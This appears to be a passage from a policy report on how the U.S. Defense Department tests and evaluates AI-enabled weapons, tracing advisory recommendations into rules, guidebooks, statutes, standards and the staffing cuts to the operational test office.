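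The complaint about late testing is also older than military AI. GAO's *Best Practices* (2000) urged the DoD to depend less on testing late in development. Leading companies judged their testing by whether they avoided "late cycle churn", the scramble to fix a serious problem found near the end, and GAO reported that this was fairly common on DoD weapons. The report came out well before any of the seven studies, so part of what those studies blamed on AI was a long-standing DoD habit.

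Agreement is more persuasive when it comes from groups that want different things. The Defense Business Board (DBB), a panel that advises the DoD on management, was looking for savings, thought testers were too cautious, and had no stake in arguing for AI test ranges. Yet DBB's *Best Practices for the Business of Test and Evaluation* (2016) also described the test infrastructure as aging and unlikely to be a feasible or cost-effective way to test future technology, such as cyber weapons and hypersonics.

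### What would count as independent evidence

The most useful evidence would be an auditor's record, across many programs, of when each serious fault was introduced, when a test could first have revealed it, when it was found, and what the repair cost. Comparing programs that tested continuously with those that tested once would then show whether continuous testing finds faults sooner. Well-run programs may be more likely to choose continuous testing, so the comparison would be fairer if the DoD assigned the method at random, at least for routine software updates.

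A smaller exercise would be enough for retrained models. If ten programs each released a new version of a classifier every month for a year, an outside team could run all 120 versions on pictures the contractors had never seen and count how many were worse than the versions they replaced. A full test every month might not be worthwhile if the count were two, but it would be essential if the count were thirty. None of the seven studies has such a count, though the argument for repeated testing depends on how large it is.

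The closest thing to independent evidence is GAO's December 2025 audit. GAO compared the DoD's written policies with four practices: involving testers early, testing in repeated cycles, using digital twins, and collecting user comments throughout. It visited three test organizations and examined documents from eight weapons programs, and found no evidence that the programs had used these practices. The findings support the complaint about one-time testing, and they rest on documents that an auditor can check, which are better evidence than testimony.

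The GAO audit covered weapons in general and did not single out AI. GAO took its four practices from its 2023 study of leading companies, so it assumed that commercial methods suit the DoD. It measured how far the department was from following those methods, but not whether programs that follow them deliver weapons with fewer faults.

### Adapting the existing tests or replacing them

The studies disagree about how much testing must change for AI. NSCAI wanted an "entirely new type" of testing, while the science board judged in 2024 that existing test processes were generally adequate for AI that recognizes tanks. The National Academies' committee called for a "radical shift" toward continuous technical integration and listed eleven major differences between testing AI and testing other systems, but it also wrote that the engineering principles behind earlier weapons apply equally to AI.

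Much of this disagreement is a difference in wording. All of these panels wanted testers to start earlier and repeat their work, and none wanted to close the test ranges. The strongest technical argument for replacement is that Tate and Sparrow found no theory of how an autonomous system's performance changes between tested conditions. Without one, a tester who repeats the usual tests every month gets more results but still cannot predict how the system will perform between those conditions.

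Defenders of the existing system can reply that much of it does not depend on that theory. Maven's testers caught a bad update by two ordinary methods, testing it on pictures the supplier had not seen and comparing it with the previous version. The DoD can therefore keep its test organizations, its independent data and its practice of repeating a surprising result. It needs new ways to choose which conditions to try and to know which requirements to test against. The Academies' committee called the second problem a "fundamental and persistent challenge".

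### Copying companies or treating war as different

The DBB admired commercial testing. It found that companies were further along in using software and simulation, knew what their tests cost, and let small, trusted teams make decisions. To reach the market quickly, some companies accept gaps in a product and rely on the next generation to fill them. That can work for a phone with a mediocre camera, but soldiers carrying a bomb jammer that misses a common type of detonator cannot wait for a later version to fix it.

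Elise Stefanik, who led a subcommittee of the House Armed Services Committee, wanted the DoD to learn from industry. At a hearing in the 2017–2018 Congress, she described a helpful discussion with Eric Schmidt about industry best practices, but added that it was "unrealistic to think that DOD will ever operate exactly like industry".

Two former operational test directors, Douglas Schmidt and Nickolas Guertin, gave the testers' fullest reply in *The Pentagon's Software Revolution and Its Testing Dilemma* (2025). Carmakers commonly test software in virtual vehicles, but Schmidt and Guertin argued that a car poses a "bounded integration challenge". A military drone may have to work with a ship, a satellite and another service's command network, all from different contractors, while an enemy jams the links. They wrote that few projects have demonstrated true operational testing of this kind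 with computer models.

In *The Pentagon's Revolution in Software-Defined Warfare and Its Testing Dilemma*, Schmidt, Guertin and John Robert of the Software Engineering Institute wrote that the difficulty of testing grows exponentially with each new link between systems. They did not show the calculation, and the growth rate depends on what one counts. Ten systems have 45 possible pairs and a hundred have 4,950, so the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of systems. Frequent updates make the growth exponential, because they multiply the combinations of software versions. If each of ten systems may be running either its old or its new software, there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations, and each added system doubles that number.

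The two sides disagree less than this suggests. Schmidt and Guertin also wanted the military to test each change as programmers make it, and to let frontline units try new versions in a "controlled and reversible way". MITRE had objected to trying new software on soldiers because a failure could hurt them. Whether the DoD can copy a commercial method may depend mostly on whether the unit can undo a mistake, which is possible with a map display but not with a missile launch.

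### The Defense Business Board against the testers

The clearest dispute over the independence of testers involved a DBB study that was not about AI. The DoD had asked the DBB to look for duplication and savings in testing as well as excellence. Bill Phillips led the three-member task group, and the DBB approved the study's 18 slides on October 20, 2016.

The DBB argued that officials have an incentive to ask for more testing, because they may be blamed for letting a faulty weapon through but are not held responsible for the cost and delay of, say, another six months of tests. As many as 30 separate entities may have to approve a large program's test plan. Different officials make different decisions from the same test data, and nobody is clearly accountable for weighing risk against cost and delay.

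The board therefore wanted testers to have a stake in a program's budget, schedule and performance. It also wanted to sharply limit the number of people who could veto a test plan, and to give the Army, Navy and Air Force more say in whether a weapon is good enough. It saw the services as the nearest equivalent to the business leaders who generally have the "final vote" in successful companies.

Michael Gilmore, the operational test director, issued a rebuttal in January 2017. The law firmly supports the case for his office. The Navy can already buy a torpedo despite poor test results, but it cannot withhold those results from the Secretary of Defense and Congress. Giving the services a stronger voice should not change that.

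The board also offered little evidence of excessive caution. Its findings listed a "perception" that the drive for zero risk was too strong. Six slides later, its recommendations stated this as fact: "Today's drive toward 'zero risk' is an impossible standard." The slides name no program whose testers demanded zero risk.

Giving testers a stake in the schedule would be the most damaging change. Program managers already have that stake, which is why the director is an outsider. If a late program hurts a tester's record, the tester has the same reason as the manager to dismiss a failed trial as a fluke. The board's findings on industry support this view, since it reported that companies value independent testing and accept or even encourage friction. A business leader who overrules the testers risks the company's sales, while a program manager may have moved to another job by the time the weapon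 is used.

The DBB was right that the DoD should state how much risk it will tolerate. No number of successful drives can prove that a robotic truck never fails. Showing with 95 percent confidence that it fails no more than once in 1,000 drives takes about 3,000 drives without a failure, but about 600 are enough if the Army will accept one failure in 200. An explicit limit could spare testers unnecessary drives and would let Congress see who chose it.

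### Sharing the data but not the verdict

In 2016 the Defense Science Board criticized the separation of developmental and operational testing, but in 2024 it wanted to keep the offices that oversee them separate. These positions are compatible if the two kinds of testers share their data and someone outside the program makes the final judgment.

Testers could share more of their findings before the final report without making its verdict less independent. Officials at the Air Force Test Center told GAO that testers historically did not share findings until the test report was signed. If a tester sees a drone's radio fail in March and the report comes out in July, the contractor may spend four months building more of the same radio.

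Schmidt and colleagues went further and proposed that validated evidence from developmental tests count toward operational findings. This would avoid repeating some trials, such as measuring a radar's range a second time. Operational testers would still need trials with tired soldiers and an enemy who reacts. They would also have to check how the developers collected the data, because otherwise they would be relying on the program's assessment of its own system.

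None of these proposals removes the risk that a tester who helps to design a system for three years will become attached to it, even without a formal stake in the schedule. Rotating testers between programs, or having someone new write the final evaluation, would reduce this risk but lose some of the knowledge that early involvement is meant to provide.

### Testing as a cause of delay or a condition for use

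Weapons programs often blame delays on problems found in testing. GAO compared testing to a "canary in the coal mine", because many programs start from unrealistic plans and testing reveals the resulting problems. The DBB could not determine how much of the delay testing itself caused, because it had found that even the cost of testing was unknown. It cited a heavily qualified estimate of about $9 billion for fiscal 2016 and gave no figure for time lost.

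The complaint that bureaucracy delays programs and the case for testing can both be correct about the same program. Suppose a drone reaches its units 24 months late. Officials took six months to approve the test plan, the program waited four months for a test range, and engineers spent fourteen months redesigning a radio that failed under jamming. Fewer vetoes might save most of the approval time. Canceling the test would save all 24 months, but the drone would arrive with a bad radio. If a tester had found the fault early, when the repair would have taken two months, the program would have saved twelve months and had a working radio.

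Schmidt and Guertin argued that cutting tests can slow the adoption of new technology, because commanders hesitate to rely on a system whose limits they do not know. They wrote after their former office had been cut, by their estimate, by 80 percent of its resources, and they had an obvious interest in defending it. They named no system that commanders had refused to use for lack of testing. The Defense Science Board and the think tanks made much the same argument about trust, also mostly without citing cases.

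In other cases, testing did not hold up fielding or production. Combat units in Iraq and Afghanistan took prototypes they needed even though these had never completed operational testing. The F-35 is a much larger example. Schmidt and colleagues reported that its combat simulator proved harder to build than expected, and that the DoD abandoned the first design and started again. The program had produced more than 1,000 aircraft by the time the simulator was ready.

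The DoD bought the F-35 and pilots flew it despite the missing tests, but its faults became more expensive to fix because engineers could correct the problems found in operational testing only after many aircraft already had them. Schmidt and colleagues called independent testing "an enabler of speed", yet they also wanted Congress to require enough time and money for operational tests even where this delays the first fielding. The second position is more accurate, because testing delays a program at the start and the savings come later, when fewer finished weapons need repair.

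## Recommendations that became rules and guidance

Between 2020 and 2025 the DoD wrote much of this advice into its own documents, whose titles do not always make clear which ones bind program managers. A manual is as binding as an instruction, while a guidebook or a framework is optional. A memorandum from the Secretary of Defense is an order, but it may be too general for anyone to check compliance. The DoD can rewrite, waive or cancel any of these documents by itself, but only Congress can change a statute.

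### What the DoD changed in the AI principles

Mark Esper, then defense secretary, adopted the five AI principles in a memorandum of February 21, 2020, about four months after the Defense Innovation Board proposed them. The Department of Defense's public announcement, *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence*, credits the board as their source. The adoption carried out the first of the board's twelve recommendations, which was to make the principles official.

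The DoD kept the names of the five principles but rewrote the text under them. It replaced the board's statement that AI systems "should" have certain qualities with the firmer "will", but most of its other changes gave the department more discretion.

| Principle | The board's version, 2019 | The DoD's version, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible | People remain responsible for development, deployment, use and outcomes | Adds "care" but drops "outcomes" |
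| Equitable | Avoid unintended bias that would inadvertently harm people | Minimize unintended bias |
| Traceable | Technical experts understand the technology | "Relevant personnel" understand it |
| Reliable | Test safety, security and robustness within a well-defined domain of use | Test safety, security and effectiveness within well-defined uses |
| Governable | People or automatic controls can shut down a system that misbehaves | The DoD can shut it down, with no mention of who or what does so |

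The announcement gives no reason for the changes. For a tester, the "reliable" principle matters most. A robust system keeps performing when conditions change, while an effective one lets a unit accomplish its mission. Suppose one tank classifier finds 95 percent of tanks in clear air and 50 percent in dust, and another finds 90 and 85 percent. If one day in ten is dusty, the first averages 90.5 percent and the second 89.5. A tester judging only by average effectiveness would choose the first, while one judging by robustness would choose the second. "Effectiveness" does have the advantage of taking the crew into account, since a classifier that works in any weather is useless if soldiers cannot read its display.

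The change from a "domain of use" to "defined uses" could make a test harder to plan. "Finding tanks in drone video" is a use, while "finding tanks in drone video over desert, in daylight, from below 3,000 meters" is closer to a domain because it includes the conditions. If a program office defines only the use and the classifier does badly over snow, the contractor can argue that it was never meant for snow, even though the definition didn't exclude it. However, the DoD's wording is easier to comply with, and the board itself had found domains very hard to define.

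Later documents restored much of what the new wording had lost. The DoD's 2024 manual on operational testing calls for test data that demonstrate robustness in diverse and changing conditions. In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* directed national security agencies to ensure that their AI is robust, which it defined as maintaining performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". This definition gives a tester reason to try pictures of snow even on a classifier meant for deserts. The board had asked for robustness only inside the domain of use.

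### From five principles to 64 tasks

The principles did not give anyone specific tasks. In May 2021 the deputy secretary of defense reaffirmed them and set six priority areas for what the DoD calls Responsible AI. The department's 2022 *Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway* divided those areas into 64 lines of effort and assigned each to an office, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published in October 2026.

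The CDAO was to supply guidance and policy, while the services and defense agencies were to do most of the work and find the people and resources for it. One of the first tasks they finished was designating or hiring Responsible AI leads. This closely resembles NSCAI's 2021 request for a full-time, senior lead in each of the armed services, although a service could "designate" someone who already had another job. The similarity does not show that the DoD took the idea from the commission.

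The 2022 pathway assigns work to offices but does not require program managers to run any particular test. The DoD's 2023 strategy for data and AI calls sound testing "imperative" for Responsible AI, but it does not require them to run any particular test either.

The CDAO's 2024 test and evaluation strategy frameworks are more useful to a tester. They cover the AI model alone, its integration with the rest of a system, its work with people, and its operational use. NSCAI had proposed the same order in 2020, although the order is natural enough that the two groups could have reached it separately. The frameworks are guidance, so a program office can test a model alone and stop there without breaking a rule.

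### Rules for software and for autonomous weapons

The Defense Innovation Board wanted AI testing to follow its 2019 software study, which had favored small, frequent releases and a separate purchasing route for software. Congress required such a route in the fiscal 2020 defense authorization act, and the DoD set out the procedures for this "software acquisition pathway" in Instruction 5000.87 in October 2020. Programs that use the pathway must deliver working software at least once a year and automate as much testing as they can.

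The requirement for frequent software releases and tests applies only to programs on the pathway, and the Defense Science Board reported in 2024 that no weapon program was using the pathway. The requirement also covers software of every kind, and it does not specify how to choose pictures for a classifier or how to determine whether a retrained one has become worse.

The DoD's policy on autonomous weapons is far more directly binding. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary, issued the original in November 2012, and *DoD Directive 3000.09* (2023) replaced it on January 25 of that year. The directive covers autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapons, including armed vehicles that a person operates remotely. One of its purposes is to make failures less likely and less harmful. The revised version kept the requirement for realistic testing and the reviews by senior officials before development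 and before fielding.

The Defense Innovation Board pointed out in 2019 that the old directive covered autonomy but not AI as such. The 2023 version requires AI in these weapons to be consistent with the AI principles. This documents the board's influence on a binding rule, although the rule refers to the DoD's wording of the principles.

The 2023 version of the directive was still the latest in March 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). In June the White House ordered the DoD to update it within 90 days and review it every year. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as pending in July and argued for tighter definitions. The deadline, which fell no later than the end of September, apparently passed without the DoD publicly announcing a new directive.

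### The 2024 manual on operational testing

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) is the most detailed binding response to the studies. It took effect on December 9, 2024, and sets procedures for the operational and live-fire testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Douglas Schmidt, then the operational test director, approved it together with its parent policy, *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024). The manual applies to every acquisition pathway, including the one for software, and to secret programs with special access controls.

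Its central requirement concerns data. A program needs four sets, each for a different purpose.

| Data set | Purpose | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Developers use it to train the model | Developers, with access for testers |
| Validation | Developers use it to check learning and adjust settings | Developers, with access for testers |
| Test | Developers and testers measure what the finished model can and cannot do | Both |
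| Independent test | Testers judge how the model will perform in operations | Testers only |

The independent set may not share any examples with the others, and it must include both familiar and new kinds of example. Suppose a contractor's classifier scores 96 percent on the shared test set and 81 percent on 1,000 independent pictures. The contractor may have tuned the model to the shared set. But if the classifier labels 564 of the 600 familiar pictures correctly (94 percent) and 246 of the 400 new ones (61.5 percent), the main problem is its weakness in new conditions. Testers can distinguish these explanations only if they report the scores for familiar and new pictures separately.

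MIT Lincoln Laboratory had recommended withheld test data in 2021, and Project Maven's testers had used it earlier. The manual made it mandatory. It also requires program managers to give testers access to the training data and technical specifications, and tells test organizations to help write contracts that secure the model's internal numbers. This access should weaken the contractor's advantage, which MITRE had worried about in 2019. It does not guarantee the records of internal reasoning that the Institute for Defense Analyses wanted, because a network's internal numbers are not enough to explain why it mistook a mine for a rock.

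The manual also addresses part of the complaint about metrics by requiring test strategies to include accuracy, precision (the share of a classifier's warnings that are right) and recall (the share of real targets it finds). A contractor who has to report all three cannot use a high accuracy figure to hide false alarms. The manual sets no pass marks, which is sensible because a scout and an artillery crew can tolerate different mistakes.

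Testers must also evaluate how people work with the system, including whether users can predict its actions and notice when it behaves unexpectedly. Live-fire testing must include attacks on AI, such as corrupted training data and inputs meant to fool the model. The National Academies' 2023 recommendations covered both subjects.

#### Testing after fielding

Under the manual, operational testing continues while troops use a system. The program manager must write criteria for when to retest, and the test strategy must include a plan for spotting changes in the system's design or surroundings. Test organizations must help detect drift in the incoming data and support ways to return to an earlier version of the software.

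The program manager writes the trigger for retesting, which is the weak point. A manager who wants to avoid interruptions could decide to retest only if accuracy falls by 20 percentage points. A classifier that dropped from 95 to 80 percent accuracy would then stay in service without a new test, despite making four times as many mistakes. For programs on the operational test director's oversight list, an outsider reviews the test strategy and can object. For other programs, the trigger depends largely on the service that wants the system. The Academies' committee had asked for a stricter requirement, that every substantive update to high-stakes AI undergo an operational test.

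#### What the manual leaves out

The manual does not apply to reinforcement learning or to generative AI, which produces text, images or code. The operational test director's office planned to add them once test procedures had matured. The exclusion reflects the state of the science, but it leaves out two kinds of AI that are especially hard to test. The manual is also inconsistent, because it tells planners to account for "hallucinations", its term for nonsensical or unfaithful generated content, which are mainly a fault of the generative systems it excludes.

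The AI principles clearly influenced the manual, which names all five, requires testers to evaluate them, and requires the test strategy to demonstrate alignment with them. The only evidence that the other studies influenced the manual is that it resembles their recommendations. The manual supplied the DoD-wide guidance that the Academies' committee had found missing in 2023, but the operational test director's staff already knew that their test designs were insufficient for AI, so the committee's finding may not have prompted the guidance.

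### The 2025 guidebook and where its advice came from

The Department of Defense's developmental testers issued a guidebook on AI-enabled systems in February 2025. Christopher Collins, who had been executive secretary of the Defense Science Board's 2024 task force, signed it. The department describes the guidebook as guidance that reflects the test community's current consensus and will need updates. Test teams can disregard it.

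Several of its passages match earlier advice, with different degrees of evidence for a connection.

The guidebook instructs testers to support the AI principles and the DoD's Responsible AI policies. This documents the Defense Innovation Board's influence, because the principles came from the Board and the guidebook refers to them by name.

It also describes developmental testing as a continuum and proposes replacing a serial, event-based approach with a "campaign of learning" that continues after fielding. The Defense Science Board had called for continuous testing in 2016 and 2024. Collins is the link between the two, and because he had co-written the DoD's own white paper on the continuum, the idea may have passed from the department to the board.

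In a third passage, the guidebook asks testers to help ensure that requirements are testable, both in principle and with a feasible test program. NSCAI had wanted a new process for writing testable requirements. The passage only resembles that proposal, since the guidebook presents the work as a traditional part of developmental testers' job that AI enlarges.

The guidebook also includes an architecture for runtime assurance, in which a monitor watches a complex component while it operates and can hand control to a simpler, safer one. The Defense Science Board proposed something similar in 2016, a second onboard processor that checks commands. Engineers have used safety monitors in many fields, so this similarity also doesn't show that the board's proposal influenced the guidebook. The guidebook's summary and introduction cite DoD strategies and principles but don't credit any advisory study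 as a source of its test methods.

The guidebook recommends formal methods to supplement physical tests, although NVIDIA's engineers had told the Academies' committee that no known formal method could prove an AI component correct. The recommendation is consistent with their view if testers prove something narrower, such as that a monitor will always stop a truck at a boundary, without trying to prove that the truck's neural network recognizes every obstacle.

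The AI guidebook excludes software that follows only rules written by people, which it says poses no new problem for testers. It would therefore not cover a robotic truck that follows such rules, however many combinations of conditions the truck faces. A companion guidebook from the Department of Defense (2025) covers autonomous systems and builds on the weapons directive and the DoD's general testing instruction. The two guidebooks treat learning and autonomy separately, which the Defense Science Board often failed to do in 2016. Like the manual, the AI guidebook leaves most discussion of generative AI to a later edition.

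### What Congress put into law

A statute is the firmest way to adopt a recommendation, but few statutes tell the DoD how to test AI. Section 238 of the fiscal 2019 defense authorization act, which predates the AI principles, gave the department's AI leadership a legal basis for policy on responsibility and assurance. The Defense Innovation Board wanted the JAIC to check compliance with the principles in a review the section required. In the 2024 manual, the DoD still cites Section 238 as the source of the CDAO's authority to lead such policy.

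Later acts mostly required the DoD to provide information. The fiscal 2024 act required the Secretary of Defense to notify Congress of changes to the directive on autonomous weapons. This lets legislators object to weaker testing rules, but it does not stop the DoD from adopting them.

The fiscal 2026 act, enacted in December 2025, put into law the purchasing changes that the DoD had announced a month earlier, according to Blank (2025), an entrepreneur who writes about defense innovation. Those changes favor fast delivery and products that companies already sell. But section 1533 of the act also ordered the department to form a team to write a common framework for assessing AI models, with a deadline in mid-2027. This resembles the joint testing framework that NSCAI proposed in 2020.

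More rules may follow. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported a Senate committee's approval of rules on AI and autonomous weapons in July 2026. Committee approval does not bind the DoD, however, and the Senate Armed Services Committee's fiscal 2027 defense bill stalled after a failed vote.

### Standards for testing AI

NSCAI had also looked to NIST, the Commerce Department's measurement agency, for standards and metrics. In March 2025 NIST began a project to write preliminary drafts of AI standards, with testing as one of two topics. NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025) outlines the testing draft, and NIST invited comments on the outline until September 12, 2025.

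NIST will give the draft to a committee led by private companies, which may propose it to the international standards bodies ISO and IEC. Those bodies could decline it, and by then NIST will have no more influence than any other contributor. Any resulting standard would be voluntary, though the DoD could make it binding on a contractor by writing it into a contract.

The outline is useful mainly for its vocabulary. It treats evaluation as judging whether a system meets certain criteria, and testing as one way to do so. Validation requires knowledge of the user and the intended use, so a developer who does not know where the Army will fly a drone cannot fully validate its classifier. The outline also warns that results apply to a particular time, because a system's surroundings may change, and that many results will be probabilities.

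It does not supply the common measures that NSCAI wanted. NIST decided against prescribing detailed methods because the field is changing too quickly. Two contractors could follow such a standard and still count false alarms differently. The institute came closer in July 2026 with AI Technology Evaluation, a platform that will use exclusive data to grade models in selected areas (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). Like the manual's independent test set, data that developers have not seen make it harder to tune a model to the test. A good grade would still be weak evidence of how a model would perform on a military task outside those areas.

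For national security systems, the White House instead told the director of national intelligence and the DoD, acting through the director of the National Security Agency, to submit standard testing methods within 120 days, or by the end of October 2026 at the latest. Two presidential advisers were to review the methods before any publication. Some may be classified, so the lack of a public document would not mean the agencies missed the deadline.

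### The 2026 strategy and the power to waive

In the AI strategy that the Department of War (2026) issued on January 9, Hegseth treated testing largely as an obstacle. He listed test and evaluation among the "blockers" that the department must eliminate and wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* quotes him as saying that barriers in testing now count as "operational risks".

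The strategy orders the under secretary for research and engineering to establish a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive any requirement not set by statute. The board cannot waive the statutory rules on operational testing, including the one that keeps contractors from running the tests, but these are older rules written for missiles and aircraft. The withheld test pictures, the monitoring plan and the triggers for new tests, which respond to the advisory studies, come from the 2024 manual, so the board can waive them.

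A waiver may sometimes be right for the low-risk uses that the Defense Innovation Board wanted to move quickly. But the strategy does not tie waivers to risk or require the waiver board to publish them. The under secretary who sets up that board also makes policy for developmental testing and, since August 2025, has supervised the CDAO. The under secretary is therefore responsible for both faster adoption and better testing and will have to choose between them. The strategy makes clear that the secretary prefers faster adoption.

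The strategy also calls for the newest commercial models to be in use within 30 days of public release. Testers could run an automated test in that time if they already had a good set of questions with known answers. Arranging a trial with troops, an enemy who reacts, and enough repetitions to measure rare mistakes would be much harder. Most of these models are generative, so the manual's detailed requirements do not cover them. Yet one of the strategy's projects would develop AI agents for battle management, from campaign planning to carrying out attacks, and another would give leading models to three million military and civilian personnel.

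The strategy still calls for continuous field experiments, feedback from operators within days, frequent updates and better simulation, all of which the Defense Science Board had favored. But it leaves out the independent check that was supposed to accompany them. The CDAO must measure how quickly AI reaches users, how much they use it and how it affects missions. The first two measures would have counted against Project Maven's testers when they held back a faulty update.

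The strategy also redefines Responsible AI to stress models without "ideological 'tuning'" and without company policies that limit lawful military use. The CDAO must align existing AI guidance with the strategy, but the strategy does not cancel any earlier document by name. The AI principles, the weapons directive, the operational testing manual and the guidebooks therefore remain in place unless the DoD revises or waives them. In October 2026 GAO still described Responsible AI as the DoD's way of carrying out the AI principles.

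The June memorandum canceled National Security Memorandum 25, the previous administration's policy on AI in national security, and its associated guidance. But it also required "rigorous" measures for security and performance, including testing, evaluation, verification and validation. A program manager who wants time to test can cite the memorandum because a presidential order outranks the secretary's strategy. However, it doesn't specify any particular test, so a manager who obtains a waiver from the manual could run a brief trial and say that the program had complied with both the memorandum and the strategy.

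The table lists the main recommendations alongside the documents that most closely address them. "Documented" means the DoD named the study or its product, and "resemblance" means only the content matches.

| Recommendation | Document | Date | Does it bind? | Connection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make the AI principles official (Defense Innovation Board, 2019) | Secretary of Defense memorandum | February 2020 | Yes, but it sets no test or threshold | Documented |
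| Base AI testing on modern software practice (Defense Innovation Board, 2019) | Instruction 5000.87 on the software pathway | October 2020 | Yes, for programs on the pathway | Probable |
| Appoint Responsible AI leads (NSCAI, 2021) | Responsible AI pathway | 2022 | It assigns tasks to offices but sets no test rule for programs | Resemblance |
| Apply the AI principles in combat as well as elsewhere (Defense Innovation Board, 2019) | Directive 3000.09 | January 2023 | Yes; an update was due in 2026 | Documented |
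| Test from the AI component outward to the mission (NSCAI, 2020) | CDAO testing frameworks | 2024 | No | Resemblance |
| Test throughout a system's life and against attacks (National Academies, 2023) | Manual 5000.101 | December 2024 | Yes, except for generative AI and reinforcement learning; the DoD can waive it | Resemblance |
| Make testing continuous (Defense Science Board, 2016 and 2024) | Guidebook on AI-enabled systems | February 2025 | No | Shared personnel; the idea may have come from the DoD |
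| Provide standards and metrics for AI (NSCAI, 2021) | NIST's outline of a testing standard | 2025 | No | Resemblance |
| Write a joint testing framework (NSCAI, 2020) | Fiscal 2026 defense authorization act, section 1533 | December 2025 | Yes, it orders the DoD to write one | Resemblance |

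## Recommendations that needed staff, ranges, tools and research money

The DoD's 2024 manual on operational testing requires testers to keep a set of data that developers have never seen. For an image classifier, someone has to collect and label the pictures, store them on a secure computer and run each new version of the model on them. The DoD could publish the rule without hiring anyone to do this. The advisory studies rarely estimated the cost of their recommendations, so officials could accept the advice without knowing how much to request.

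### People who can test AI

The DoD was short of testers before it needed them for AI. Harper reported in *DOD faces workforce challenges for AI test and evaluation* that Jon Elliott, who led testing at the CDAO when the office was new, said testers who also understood AI were very hard to find. He thought the DoD could hire AI specialists and teach them how it tests, or teach experienced testers how neural networks work.

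Elliott's example was a truck that testers drive 5,000 miles around a track to measure its reliability. On a two-mile track, that is 2,500 laps. The laps test the engine and axles well, but they test a self-driving truck's software only on the same few bends. Someone has to know enough about the software to choose different conditions.

The department has also had trouble counting its AI workforce. GAO recommended that the CDAO set a timeline for defining and identifying that workforce, and the DoD partly agreed. In August 2024 the DoD planned to code the relevant jobs by September 2026 so that it could count them in personnel records. It also said it needed more money to carry out the recommendation fully. By September 2025 it had given GAO no further information. In 2023 the National Academies had asked the Air Force to count its people with AI testing skills, a task that is harder without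 a common definition of AI work.

By February 2026 the DoD had reported 378 specific uses of AI. If each needed one retest a year, and each retest took two people two weeks, the work would total 1,512 weeks, or roughly 34 people working 45 weeks a year. If contractors retrained every model monthly and each version needed the same test, the DoD would need about 400 people. Many of these uses are probably low-risk and need less testing, and software can automate some tests, but a handful of experts could not do the rest.

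### GAO's October 2026 report

GAO's report on Responsible AI has the clearest staffing figures. GAO describes the task of the CDAO's Responsible AI Division as speeding up AI adoption by building trust through assessment, testing and monitoring, though the division is not a test organization. A 2023 memo authorized ten Responsible AI positions, including one for an AI ethicist, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026). By February 2026 the office had filled three, as Oliverio reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026). CDAO officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill the others while the office was restructuring.

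In April 2026, 29 of the 64 lines of effort in the DoD's 2022 plan for Responsible AI were still unfinished. This count is a crude measure of progress, because naming a Responsible AI lead and building a new test tool could each count as one line of effort.

The council that coordinates this work across the department did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials blamed competing work, including a toolkit for generative AI. Officials from four parts of the DoD told GAO that during the gap they had problems that collaboration could have helped with. The Air Force, for example, had trouble getting information about other organizations' practices while it built its own oversight system. The council has resumed its meetings but still has no charter that sets its duties or how often it must meet.

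GAO also surveyed ten parts of the DoD between June 12 and August 14, 2025, and asked each about one AI use case. They included all the armed services within the DoD, Special Operations Command, Cyber Command and three defense agencies. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* gives several of the answers:

| Subject | Answers for the ten cases |
|---|---|
| Continuous monitoring of the AI's outputs after deployment | Seven said it would happen, and three did not know |
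| Operational risks | Six offices had identified them, and four had not |
| Requirements that match the DoD's Responsible AI tenets | Four said their case had none |

The three respondents who did not know about monitoring are the most relevant to testing, because every study since 2016 had called for checks to continue after fielding. GAO warned that the survey's results do not generalize, and CDAO officials thought the true number of use cases was probably higher than 378, so the survey cannot establish how common the problem is. The seven favorable answers are also weak evidence, because they describe only what offices expected to do.

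GAO recommended that the DoD give the council a charter and address the Responsible AI Division's staffing needs. It also suggested that Congress consider ordering the department to carry out GAO's earlier recommendations on AI collaboration and the AI workforce, which were still open in May 2026. The DoD agreed with both new recommendations by email, and GAO lists them as open. Issuing the charter takes little more than a signature, but staffing the division means hiring during a reorganization that has so far discouraged it.

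### The 2025 cuts to the operational test office

The Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), Hegseth's order of May 27, limited the office to 30 civilians and 15 military personnel and ended its contractors' work within seven days. The office could request contractors again after 60 days, subject to the deputy secretary's review.

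GAO gives the number of authorized civilian positions in each unit before and after the order.

| Unit | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
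| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

GAO elsewhere counts 126 authorized civilian positions before the order, 106 of them filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). The table may omit units that the office later eliminated. Military Times reports that one of those units handled strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies. By either count, the office regained some positions but remained at about half its former size or less.

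#### The reasons for the cuts and their effects

Hegseth based his complaint about redundant work on an internal review and wrote that the changes would save more than $300 million a year. His memo does not name the review or explain the savings estimate. Eliminating 96 civilian positions would save $24 million a year if each cost $250,000, so most of the savings would have to come from contractors and other spending. GAO found that the changes had streamlined some processes, which partly supports the DoD's argument.

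The number of programs under the director's oversight fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. Before the order, the office had about two programs for each authorized civilian position. With 173 programs, it had almost six per position at 30 positions and just under four at 45. The load on each program analyst was heavier, because some of these positions are administrative. Some of the removed programs had finished testing, merged with others or ended, so the cuts do not explain every removal.

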